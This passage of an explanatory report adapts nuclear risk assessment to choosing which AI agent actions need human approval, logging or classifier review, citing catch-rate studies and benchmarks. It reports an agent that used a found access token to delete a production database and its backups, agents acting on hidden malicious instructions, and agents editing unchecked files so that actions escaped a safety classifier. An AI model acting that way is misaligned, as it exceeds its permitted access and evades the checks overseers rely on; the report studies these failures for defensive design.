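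These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include employment and credit assessment systems. They will apply to high-risk AI inside other products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

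The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, is guidance from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. Its companion report on agents accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Companies can relax approval as an agent proves reliable. For rare disasters, though, a clean record builds confidence slowly, as it does for valves that seldom fail.

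The companion report also cites Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which gives four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. The unusual behaviour trigger could catch the live deletion even if nobody had labelled the database, provided the agent normally worked only on test data.

### What these methods lack beside a PRA

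No method here does all three things a PRA does: define a top event, estimate how often each route leads to it, and add up those frequencies.

| Method | Defined top event | Probability or frequency | Total across actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes tiers | No | No | Limits the number of changes, not their risk |
| AURA | No | No, only ratings | Can pool scores |
| Auto mode | No, only lists of forbidden harms | No | Counts denials |
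| AgentTrust | No | No | Tracks seven sequences |
| ProbGuard | Yes, the unsafe states | Yes, from recorded runs | Within one run |
| Karim and colleagues | Yes, for each path | Yes, but from assigned values | No |

Checking each action separately leaves the total risk unmeasured, which matters because agents act so often. If an agent makes 10,000 calls, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious loss, the chance of at least one such loss is about 1%. Every call might pass its own check without anyone having decided whether a 1% risk is acceptable.

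### Risk matrices and the case for simple tiers

Tiers based on likelihood and impact can also be unreliable for comparing risks. Such grids are called risk matrices, and Tony Cox argues in the 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

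Suppose a company's risk matrix rates probabilities of at least 1% and losses of at least £10,000 as high. An action with a 1% chance of losing £10,000 rates high on both. An action with a 0.9% chance of losing £10 million rates high only on loss. The matrix ranks the first action above the second, although the first has an expected loss of £100 and the second has an expected loss of £90,000.

Mistakes like this are most common when the less likely events do more harm. Ranking risks at random can then work better than using the matrix, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's article. Agent actions may often follow this pattern, with many small slips and very rare disasters.

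In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) lists 24 such problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. One of these problems, doing arithmetic with ranks, may also apply to AURA. A privacy rating of 0.8 does not necessarily mean twice as much harm as 0.4, and averaging it with a reversibility rating assumes the two scales are comparable.

Cox himself concluded only that risk matrices "should be used with caution" and with an explanation of the judgements behind them. Julian Talbot (2018) defends them as a quick way to prompt discussion, set priorities fairly consistently and direct attention to the largest risks.

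Simple tiers are easier to defend when they leave out probability, as the Kubernetes table does. An engineer can read its twelve cells in a minute and argue with any of them, which is much harder with a score of 58 or 966,412. The table also doesn't require failure rates that nobody knows. Nuclear plant engineers similarly count the remaining backups in the defence-in-depth check without estimating how often each one fails.

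This defence is convincing for extreme cases, since nobody needs a probability to decide that an agent should not delete a live database on its own. It is weaker for the many changes between the extremes. The Kubernetes table requires approval for every direct change to a live system, whether the agent is restarting a minor service or altering how customers pay. If there are hundreds of these changes a day, reviewers need a way to tell which ones deserve a careful look.

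## Applying importance measures to agent actions

Importance measures could help separate risky changes from the many others that a simple table groups with them. But engineers designed the measures for equipment, so a company first has to work out what the nuclear terms mean for an agent.

### What the nuclear terms correspond to

An agent's action is more like a maintenance job than a pump. A pump is part of the plant all year, and its failure matters only if the plant needs it while it is broken. An action happens at a particular moment and can start an accident if it goes wrong, as the broken pipe did in the earlier example. The equivalents of pumps and valves are the safeguards that can then prevent a loss, such as backups, limits on access or a delay before a deletion takes effect.

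A simple model needs a top event and three numbers for each action class:

- N, the number of actions per year;
- e, the chance that an action is wrong;
- h, the chance that a wrong action causes the top event.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) gives a usable definition of "wrong", under which a tool call fails if it is invalid for the task, the operator's policy, the tool or the state of the system. A correctly written command therefore counts as wrong if it is sent to the wrong database.

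| Nuclear PRA | Agent risk model |
|---|---|
| Core damage | The top event, such as losing customer data for good |
| Frequency of an initiating event | N × e, the number of wrong actions per year |
| Conditional core damage probability | h |
| Core damage frequency | The sum of N × e × h over all classes |
| Risk added by one maintenance job | e × h, the risk added by one action |

The sum is the expected number of losses per year. Zhang and colleagues point out that expected harm can be added up this way even if the mistakes are not independent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides risk similarly, into how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end and how much harm it does. Its method is for large dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks rather than single tool calls.

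Actions have to be classed by what they do, not by which tool they use. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent benchmark, 79.8% of tool calls went to shell and session tools, so sorting by tool would put most actions in one class.

### How concentrated the risk is

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether some actions matter more than others. They ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. For each run, they counted the actions that change state, such as refunds and cancellations, and the actions that only gather information, then measured how far each count was from the count in a correct solution.

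State-changing actions made up 14–18% of the steps. Each extra or missing state-changing action reduced the odds of completing the task by 87–96% in airline tasks and 55–92% in shop tasks, depending on the model. Each extra or missing information-gathering step reduced the odds by only 1–19%.

Part of this result arises because the benchmark grades a run largely by the final state of the database, which an unnecessary refund changes and an unnecessary lookup does not. Task failure is also different from harm. "State-changing" is a coarse label, and Cuadron and colleagues ask the user to confirm every action it covers, which interrupts the user in about one turn out of six.

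Zhang and colleagues studied how best to choose which actions to check. In their simulation, 58% of actions only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. They ranked the actions in three ways and gave the top-ranked ones the strongest available check, using the same amount of computation each time.

| Ranked by | Tasks with a serious error | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
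|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence of failure | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Chance × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Without any checks, 32.76% of tasks had a serious error. The comparison is biased toward the methods in the two lower rows, because they sent about twice as many actions to a person and the simulation assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures. The simulation also assigned high consequences to irreversible actions from the start, so it cannot show that real risk is concentrated. The results do suggest that estimating the consequence well matters more than estimating the chance of failure well.

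Anthropic scored the risk of real tool calls from 1 to 10. Groups of calls that deployed fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and those that routinely monitored system health averaged 1.1. The deployments might be thousands of times as dangerous as the monitoring, but a ten-point scale can't show a difference that large. None of these studies counted actual losses by type of action, so the premise that a few actions carry most of the risk is plausible but unproven.

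### A worked example

Suppose a software company uses agents for a year, and the top event is the permanent loss of customer data. All the numbers below are invented.

| Action class | N | e | h | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 500,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000005 |
| Editing code on a branch | 50,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0005 |
| Sending outside messages | 2,000 | 0.005 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 |
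| Migrating the production database | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Changing backup settings | 10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| **Total** | **552,110** | | | **0.011555** |

A branch is a separate copy of the code that does not affect customers until somebody merges it. A migration changes the structure of a database and may move or delete data. An outside message, such as a request that the hosting company close the wrong account, could cause a loss. The total is about one loss every 87 years.

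The values of e differ by at most a factor of ten, while the values of h differ by a factor of a million. The ranking of single actions therefore depends almost entirely on h. In this example, ranking by h alone gives the same order as ranking by e × h.

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is each class's share of total risk. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is calculated by assuming that a part has failed. The natural equivalent for agent actions is to assume that every action in a class is wrong, so e becomes 1.

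| Action class | FV | RAW | Above a nuclear cut-off? | Risk per action (e × h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 0.0004 | 1.4 | No | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Editing code | 0.043 | 5.3 | Yes | 10⁻⁸ |
| Outside messages | 0.087 | 18 | Yes | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Database migrations | 0.865 | 87 | Yes | 10⁻⁴ |
| Backup settings | 0.0043 | 5.3 | Yes, on RAW only | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

RAW suits agent actions poorly because, while a broken pump is an ordinary condition, an agent getting all 50,000 code edits wrong is not. The nearest realistic case is an attacker taking control of the agent, which would set e to 1 in every class at once and multiply the total by 113. The attacker could raise the total further by choosing the most damaging actions.

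### From two groups to three levels

Every class except file reading is significant under the nuclear cut-offs, an FV above 0.005 or a RAW above 2. If the company required approval for all of those classes, people would have to review 52,110 actions a year, or 143 a day. About 96% of those actions would be code edits, which account for 4% of the risk.

Risk per action distinguishes actions that the nuclear cut-offs group together. A single migration has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 in 100 million for a single code edit. Code edits matter only because there are so many of them. Logging suits them because a person or program can search the log for patterns and reverse a bad edit before anyone merges it.

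| Classes that need approval | Approvals per year | Share of modelled risk they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Migrations and backup settings | 110 | 87% |
| The same, plus outside messages | 2,110 | 96% |
| The same, plus code edits | 52,110 | 99.96% |

The actions in the first row make up 0.02% of the actions and carry 87% of the risk. A person sees each of them, but some of that risk may remain.

Ratios can also mislead when the agent's reliability changes. Suppose the agent makes ten times as many mistakes of every kind. Every FV stays the same, because each class's risk and the total both rise tenfold. RAW falls, because the total is higher while the worst case is no worse. The RAW of backup settings drops from 5.3 to 1.4, so under the nuclear criteria this class no longer needs strict treatment, and the less reliable agent would get less oversight. Risk per action, in contrast, rises when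 the agent makes more mistakes. For outside messages it goes from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was the level for backup settings before the change.

A company could also change the result by redrawing the classes. If it divided the 2,000 messages into 20 equal types, each type would have an FV of 0.0043 and a RAW of 1.9. None would reach a cut-off, although the agent would be sending the same messages and each message would carry the same risk as before.

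When one exaggerated contributor hides the others, NEI's remedy is to recalculate the measures without it. Leaving out migrations raises the FV of backup settings to 0.032, well above the cut-off. But it also raises the RAW of file reading to 4.2, so every class becomes significant and the sorting is useless. Fixed limits avoid this problem, which would also arise if the company made its migrations perfectly safe.

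### How the state of the system changes the risk

For migrations, h = 0.01 could be the product of two probabilities, a 0.1 chance that a wrong migration destroys data and a 0.1 chance that restoring the backup then fails. If the backups have stopped working, restoring always fails and h rises to 0.1. The total risk then rises from 0.0116 to 0.1016 per year, almost ninefold, even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

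This is why the low FV of backup settings is misleading. Wrong migrations destroy data 0.1 times a year on average (100 × 0.01 × 0.1). If the agent switches off the backups by mistake and nobody notices for 18 days, the chance that one of those migrations happens in that time is 0.1 × 18/365, or about 0.005, which is the h in the table. If nobody noticed for a year, h would be about 0.1 and backup settings would account for 8% of the total risk. A daily test that the backups can be restored would therefore lower the risk from both migrations and backup settings.

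An incident in April 2026 shows how much the consequences of an action can depend on conditions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that an agent running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface. The interface carried out the request immediately, with no way to undo it. Anyone who deleted the same database through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

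The h of this deletion therefore depended on the route as well as on the database. Multiplying the chance of destroying data by the chance of a failed restore would also have been a mistake, because the same request deleted both the data and its backups. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a storage volume deletes all of its backups. A risk model should treat such an action as a common-cause failure.

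After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by every route. The delay lowers h whether or not a reviewer is paying attention, so it is probably a better safeguard than an approval gate.

Software can take the current state into account when it evaluates an action. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that holds each action just before it takes effect and checks it against earlier events in the session. It can detect, for example, that a value from a protected source is about to leave through a restricted channel, even if another agent handled it in between. For migrations, the software would need to check which database the command will reach and when its backup was last restored successfully.

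### Small actions that add up

In the example, file reading, code edits and messages together add 0.0015 expected losses per year, or 13% of the total, though each action is much less risky than a migration. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of many independent risks leads to harm as 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, where p is the probability that a given risk leads to harm. This chance can approach 1 even if every p is small.

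The same work then averages the result over the number of uses, so that it doesn't grow with the number of skills an agent has. This is reasonable for comparing agents but would make a cumulative limit ineffective, because an agent that takes ten times as many actions would get the same score while causing ten times as many losses.

Nuclear plants limit the risk that temporary changes add over time, and an agent's harness could keep a similar running total. Zhang and colleagues tried this in their simulation. Each unchecked action used up part of a budget for the task, and once the budget ran out, further actions had to be checked. Serious errors rose from 7.02% of tasks to 11.82% with the same amount of computation. The budget tended to run out late in a task, and the system then checked whatever actions came next, which were often harmless.

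This is a good argument against sending single actions for review once a budget is used up, but a weaker one against cumulative limits in general. The version with a budget sent 4.3% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% without it, and did about as well as the original method did with equally few approvals. A limit could instead pause the agent so that a person can look at the whole sequence at once.

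Zhang and colleagues prove that a running total keeps harm below the limit only if each entry is at least as high as the true risk at that moment. Best estimates do not meet this condition, because some of them are too low. The condition is even harder to meet when earlier steps make later ones riskier. Suppose an agent shortens how long the company keeps backups, deletes some old copies and then runs a migration. Adding the average risks of the three steps would underestimate the danger of the sequence, so the software has to recalculate h after each step.

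### A decision rule

A company could combine these points in a rule like the following, again with invented limits:

1. A person approves any action whose e × h is at least 10⁻⁶ in the current state of the system.
2. A person also approves any action that could weaken a protection that other actions rely on, whatever its score.
3. If an action class adds at least 10⁻⁴ expected losses per year, the harness logs its remaining actions and somebody reviews the log.
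4. Other actions run freely.
5. The harness adds up e × h for all actions that nobody approved. When the sum reaches 10⁻⁵, the agent pauses until a person has reviewed the sequence, and the count starts again.

Under this rule, migrations and backup settings need approval, code edits and messages need logging, and agents can read files freely. Either 1,000 code edits or 20 messages would reach the cumulative limit. At the assumed volumes, the agents would pause about 150 times a year. Including the 110 approvals, people would make about five decisions a week. The company should also keep a yearly total that does not restart, because restarting a count can hide a large accumulated risk.

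The second part of the rule covers backup settings even if someone has badly underestimated their risk. It serves the same purpose as the nuclear defence-in-depth check. Actions that nobody has classified should also need approval, as they do in several existing systems.

Outside messages are only a factor of two below the approval limit, so the company should look at them more closely. Suppose that nearly all of their risk comes from 50 messages a year to the hosting company, each with an h of about 0.004 and an e × h of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Requiring approval for only those 50 outside messages would bring the total number of approvals to 160 and cover about 96% of the modelled risk, almost the same share as requiring approval for all 2,000.

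### Choosing the harm and the limits

PocketOS got its data back, as Tom's Hardware also reported, so the incident would not count as a loss under the example's top event, but customers still had a 30-hour outage. If the company chose "customers lose access to their data for a day" as its top event, backups would help much less, because restoring a database takes time. If every destroyed database led to such an outage, h for migrations would be 0.1 and migrations would cause one outage every ten years.

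Counting disclosure of confidential data as a harm would also change the ranking. If one wrong message in a hundred revealed customer data, a single message would carry a disclosure risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times its risk in the data-loss model, and would need approval. A company that cares about several harms needs a model for each, and can give every action the strictest level it gets from any model.

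The approval limit can be set by comparing costs. Approval is worthwhile if e × h, multiplied by the cost of the loss and the share of harm that reviewers stop, is greater than the cost of a review. If a loss costs £10 million, reviewers stop half of the harm and a review costs £5, the limit for e × h is 5 / (10,000,000 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁶.

The cost assigned to a loss is a value judgement. Much of the harm falls on customers, who have no say in the calculation. If the company counted their losses too and arrived at £100 million, the limit would drop to 10⁻⁷ and every outside message would need approval. One loss in 87 years may seem acceptable to a single firm, but if 1,000 firms accepted the same risk, about 12 of them would lose their customers' data every year.

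In some industries a regulator makes this judgement. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. Systems for agents mostly leave the judgement to the operator. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), a paper on agents that manage wireless networks, gives weights of 0.3 each to the type of action and how out of date the agent's information is, and 0.2 each to conflicts and competition for resources. It calls these weights and its thresholds "hand-assigned operator defaults".

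*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones, calibrates its threshold by the share of steps that are both harmful and carried out. This is better than guessing a threshold, but somebody still has to decide what share is tolerable.

### Where the numbers could come from

A company can count N from its logs if they record each call's arguments and the system it reached. It can estimate e by having experts check a random sample. If e is 0.01, a sample of 1,000 code edits should contain about ten wrong ones. For migrations, the company would expect only one mistake a year, so it would have to supplement the logs with tests.

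*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, tested 13 models on 716 programming tasks in realistic project folders. Some folders contained hidden malicious instructions, others offered a tempting but dangerous shortcut, and others held a warning, such as a sign that the database was live. Even the best model committed a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs. Because every task contained a hazard, this rate can't be used directly as an estimate of e. But a company that found a similar hazard in 1 in 100 of its own tasks could multiply the two figures to get an e of about 0.005 from such hazards.

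Asking the agent how risky its own action is would be easier but less reliable. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models that are now old on 328 risky situations. The models recognised over 98% of the dangers from an abstract description, but on average only 78.2% from a record of the actual steps. When they had to act in the same situations, they behaved safely in fewer than 26%. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed the first two tests. Tang and colleagues then had the same model check each proposed action in a separate step, using an abstract description of the situation, which reduced risky actions by 55.3%. A company that uses a model to estimate e or h should therefore probably ask for the estimate in a separate check, even if the same model also chooses the actions.

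Logs are less useful for predicting what a new approval gate would do. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-step run in which a monitor scores the steps 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 for danger. A gate set at 0.94 would stop the run at the third step. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point, nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented it. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the timing of the harm raised the upper bound on the harm rate by up to 2.5 times.

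A gate that blocks an action and lets the agent try something else is harder to assess, because the old log contains no blocked actions. Using a log of 7,200 runs, Zhao and colleagues could not decide whether to adopt either of two such gates. They then used saved copies of the system to restart only the runs that each gate would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as live tests and took half as many agent calls. Human approval often works this way, so a company can't assume that N and e will stay the same after it introduces approval.

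To estimate h, a company can run wrong migrations on a copy of the database and try to restore the backups. Where such a test isn't possible, it can ask experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss the differences and then estimate again. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, and a simulation draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as extra estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts.

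The ranges show where better estimates would change a decision. Suppose experts think each h in the example could be five times too high or too low. Migrations would need approval anywhere in that range, backup settings would at most reach the limit, and code edits would stay far below it. The risk of an outside message could be anywhere from 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which includes values on both sides of the limit, so the company should improve that estimate first.

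## How much risk human approval and logging remove

Under the decision rule in the worked example, a person reviews every database migration and every change to backup settings. These actions account for 87% of the modelled risk, but a review removes risk only when the reviewer refuses a harmful action. Measured catch rates (the share of harmful actions that a check stops) range from about 5% to 94%, depending on who or what does the checking and what the researchers counted as dangerous.

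### How a PRA treats human error

Human reliability analysis produces figures like the one-in-ten chance, in the pipe-break example, that operators fail to start the backup supply. One fairly simple method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC.

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells the analyst to decide first whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting instruments to deciding to act, so approving a command is almost entirely diagnosis. A simple action such as pressing a button starts with an error probability of 0.001, and a diagnosis starts with 0.01. The analyst then rates eight conditions: the time available, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty and how well the work is organised. For each condition that clearly affects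 performance, the analyst multiplies the starting probability by a set factor.

Several bad conditions together can push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H then uses an adjusted formula:

P = P₀M / (P₀(M − 1) + 1)

Here P₀ is the starting probability and M is the product of the multipliers. Suppose a reviewer is tired, has no training and faces a cryptic command, and the made-up multipliers for these conditions are 5, 10 and 5, so M is 250. If P₀ is 0.01, multiplying it by M gives 2.5, which is impossible for a probability, while the formula gives 0.72.

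Analysts expect most errors during a nuclear accident to have a probability between 0.0001 and 0.1. These figures describe trained crews with written procedures and alarms. A company that applied even the highest figure, 0.1, to an approval gate would assume that reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6%. Reproducing that rate in SPAR-H would take a combined multiplier of about 630. The company therefore needs catch rates measured on approval decisions.

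The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, splits a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. A reviewer can fail at any of the first three. They may not notice the dangerous part of a command, may not understand what it would do, or may understand it and approve it anyway.

### Why a second check can add little

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. Human reliability analysts are wary of this calculation because one person's mistake often makes the next person's more likely. SPAR-H takes five levels of dependence from THERP, an older method. In the table, P is the chance that the second reviewer would miss the action when working alone, here 10%.

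| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses it after the first has | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) attributes dependence between errors to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next. A wrong diagnosis makes a second error more likely, unlike a slip of the hand. A new crew or a long gap between tasks may not correct the mistaken belief, because a whole organisation can share it. New information can correct it if it is strong enough to change people's minds.

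Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor losing cooling water during a shutdown. In the accident model, the operators disbelieve their instruments and then have 70 minutes to inject more water. Whaley and Kelly treat a failure to inject as independent of the first mistake, because by then the pumps would be malfunctioning and setting off alarms the operators could not explain away.

SPAR-H also has a rule for people who check each other's work. The analyst assumes at least moderate dependence if the third person in a series makes an error, and at least high dependence if the fourth does. Whaley and Kelly limit this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, particularly when they trust the operator and don't use a form.

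A second reviewer who also sees that a command will reach the live database is more likely to disagree with the first reviewer than one who reads only the same one-line command in the approval prompt.

### What people and the classifier caught

Anthropic compared people with its classifier, the AI model that allows or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

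The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
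| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People and the classifier both missed 110 commands (10.4%). If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 100 (0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5%). That difference is small, but people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%). Commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to spot. If every session were a separate trial, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few frequently repeated ones could also produce it.

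The number of commands blocked depends on how a company combines the two checks. If an action runs only when both the person and the classifier allow it, together they stop 943 commands (89.6%), which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the classifier instead refers its objections to a person who makes the final decision, and that person is as careless as the testers, only 137 commands (13%) stay blocked. People would probably take more care if they knew that the classifier had objected, but they would have to take far more care to match the classifier alone.

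The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product it tested.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions in auto mode, 2.4% contained such an action.

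Users chose their own mode, so this was not a controlled comparison. Those working on live systems may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. Serious harm was 2.6 times as common with manual approval, a smaller difference than in the experiment, where the testers missed 7.8 times as many commands as the classifier did. The difference may be smaller because developers are more careful with their own code than paid testers are, or because the classifier does worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

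In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted inside Anthropic. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so the test probably contained too few of the dangers that people overlook. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

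### A harder test for the classifier

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files from storage. The aim of each request was clear, but many were vague about exact targets. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

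Ji and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything outside a list of permitted targets. When a user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the list contained only that user's jobs for that ticket in the right queue. Cancelling a colleague's job was unsafe, although the command differed from a permitted one by only a few characters. In Anthropic's experiment, the command was clearly dangerous. A check for destructive commands can do well there but badly on Ji and colleagues' requests, where safety depends on who owns the target. The classifier does not receive the output of earlier commands, which often contains the owner's name.

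Part of the 81% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without a check, and the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files there. When the usual command was missing, the agent edited the list instead. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it checked (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. One task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of auto mode's 115 misses. Without it, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions (64%).

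Ji and colleagues deliberately made the test hard and warn against comparing its result directly with Anthropic's 17%. They ran each request once, with one model, on the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. The test did not include human reviewers, so it does not show that they would have caught more.

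### What the catch rates mean for database migrations

In the worked example, migrations cause 0.01 of the 0.011555 expected losses per year, or 86.5%. Multiplying that share by a catch rate gives the share of total risk that a check on migrations would remove.

| Check on migrations | Catch rate | Total modelled risk removed | Years per expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 87 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 4% | 90 |
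| All testers | 13.6% | 12% | 98 |
| Classifier on ambiguous requests | 29.7% | 26% | 116 |
| Classifier on clearly dangerous commands | 89% | 77% | 376 |

Each row assumes that an agent does not find another harmful route after a refusal.

The last row is probably too optimistic for migrations. A wrong migration may be a normal command run on the wrong database, which is closer to the mistakes Ji and colleagues studied than to a clearly dangerous command. The company could improve the classifier's chances by giving it a list of live databases.

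A weak review can still be worth the money. At the earlier figures of £10 million per loss and £5 per review, checking 100 migrations costs £500 a year, and a catch rate of 13.6% avoids an expected loss of £13,600. But less effective reviewers should review fewer kinds of action. The earlier approval limit of 10⁻⁶ per action assumed that reviewers stop half of the harm. The limit rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ if they catch 13.6%, and to 10⁻⁵ if they catch 5%. At 5%, reviewing changes to backup settings, which carry a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ each, would therefore cost more than it saves.

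### Whether people read rare requests more carefully

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company in the example would ask for about two approvals a week, so its reviewers should perform more like testers early in a session. Even those testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session can explain only part of the problem.

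*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. If so, a system that relaxes its permissions after a user repeatedly approves the same action may be relying on careless approvals. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

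Prompts can also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts were a factor in 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes a whole piece of work, which may be easier to judge than a single command. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and most single commands are harmless. The gap is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it does not measure how many dangers they catch.

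Rare requests also have a disadvantage, because reviewers seldom see a bad one. If 1% of migrations are wrong, someone who reviews 100 a year will see one bad migration on average. People who search images for targets such as weapons in luggage tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. A reviewer who has approved dozens of good migrations may similarly stop expecting a bad one. Whaley and colleagues note that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, but answering two requests a week is a different kind of task. None of these studies measured what share of bad requests people catch when they see only a few high-risk requests a week.

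A company could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends as a way to detect failing oversight. When reviewers miss planted errors, the company can give them a break, change reviewers or provide more training. Planted errors are almost the only way to estimate the catch rate for migrations, because a real error occurs only about once a year. If reviewers stop 30 of 50 planted migrations, their catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. However, planting that many would also teach reviewers to expect bad requests. As in Anthropic's experiment, a planted command must not run when a reviewer approves it.

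*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when a system asks for too many approvals. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan tested this on 125 mostly difficult agent actions.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
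|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

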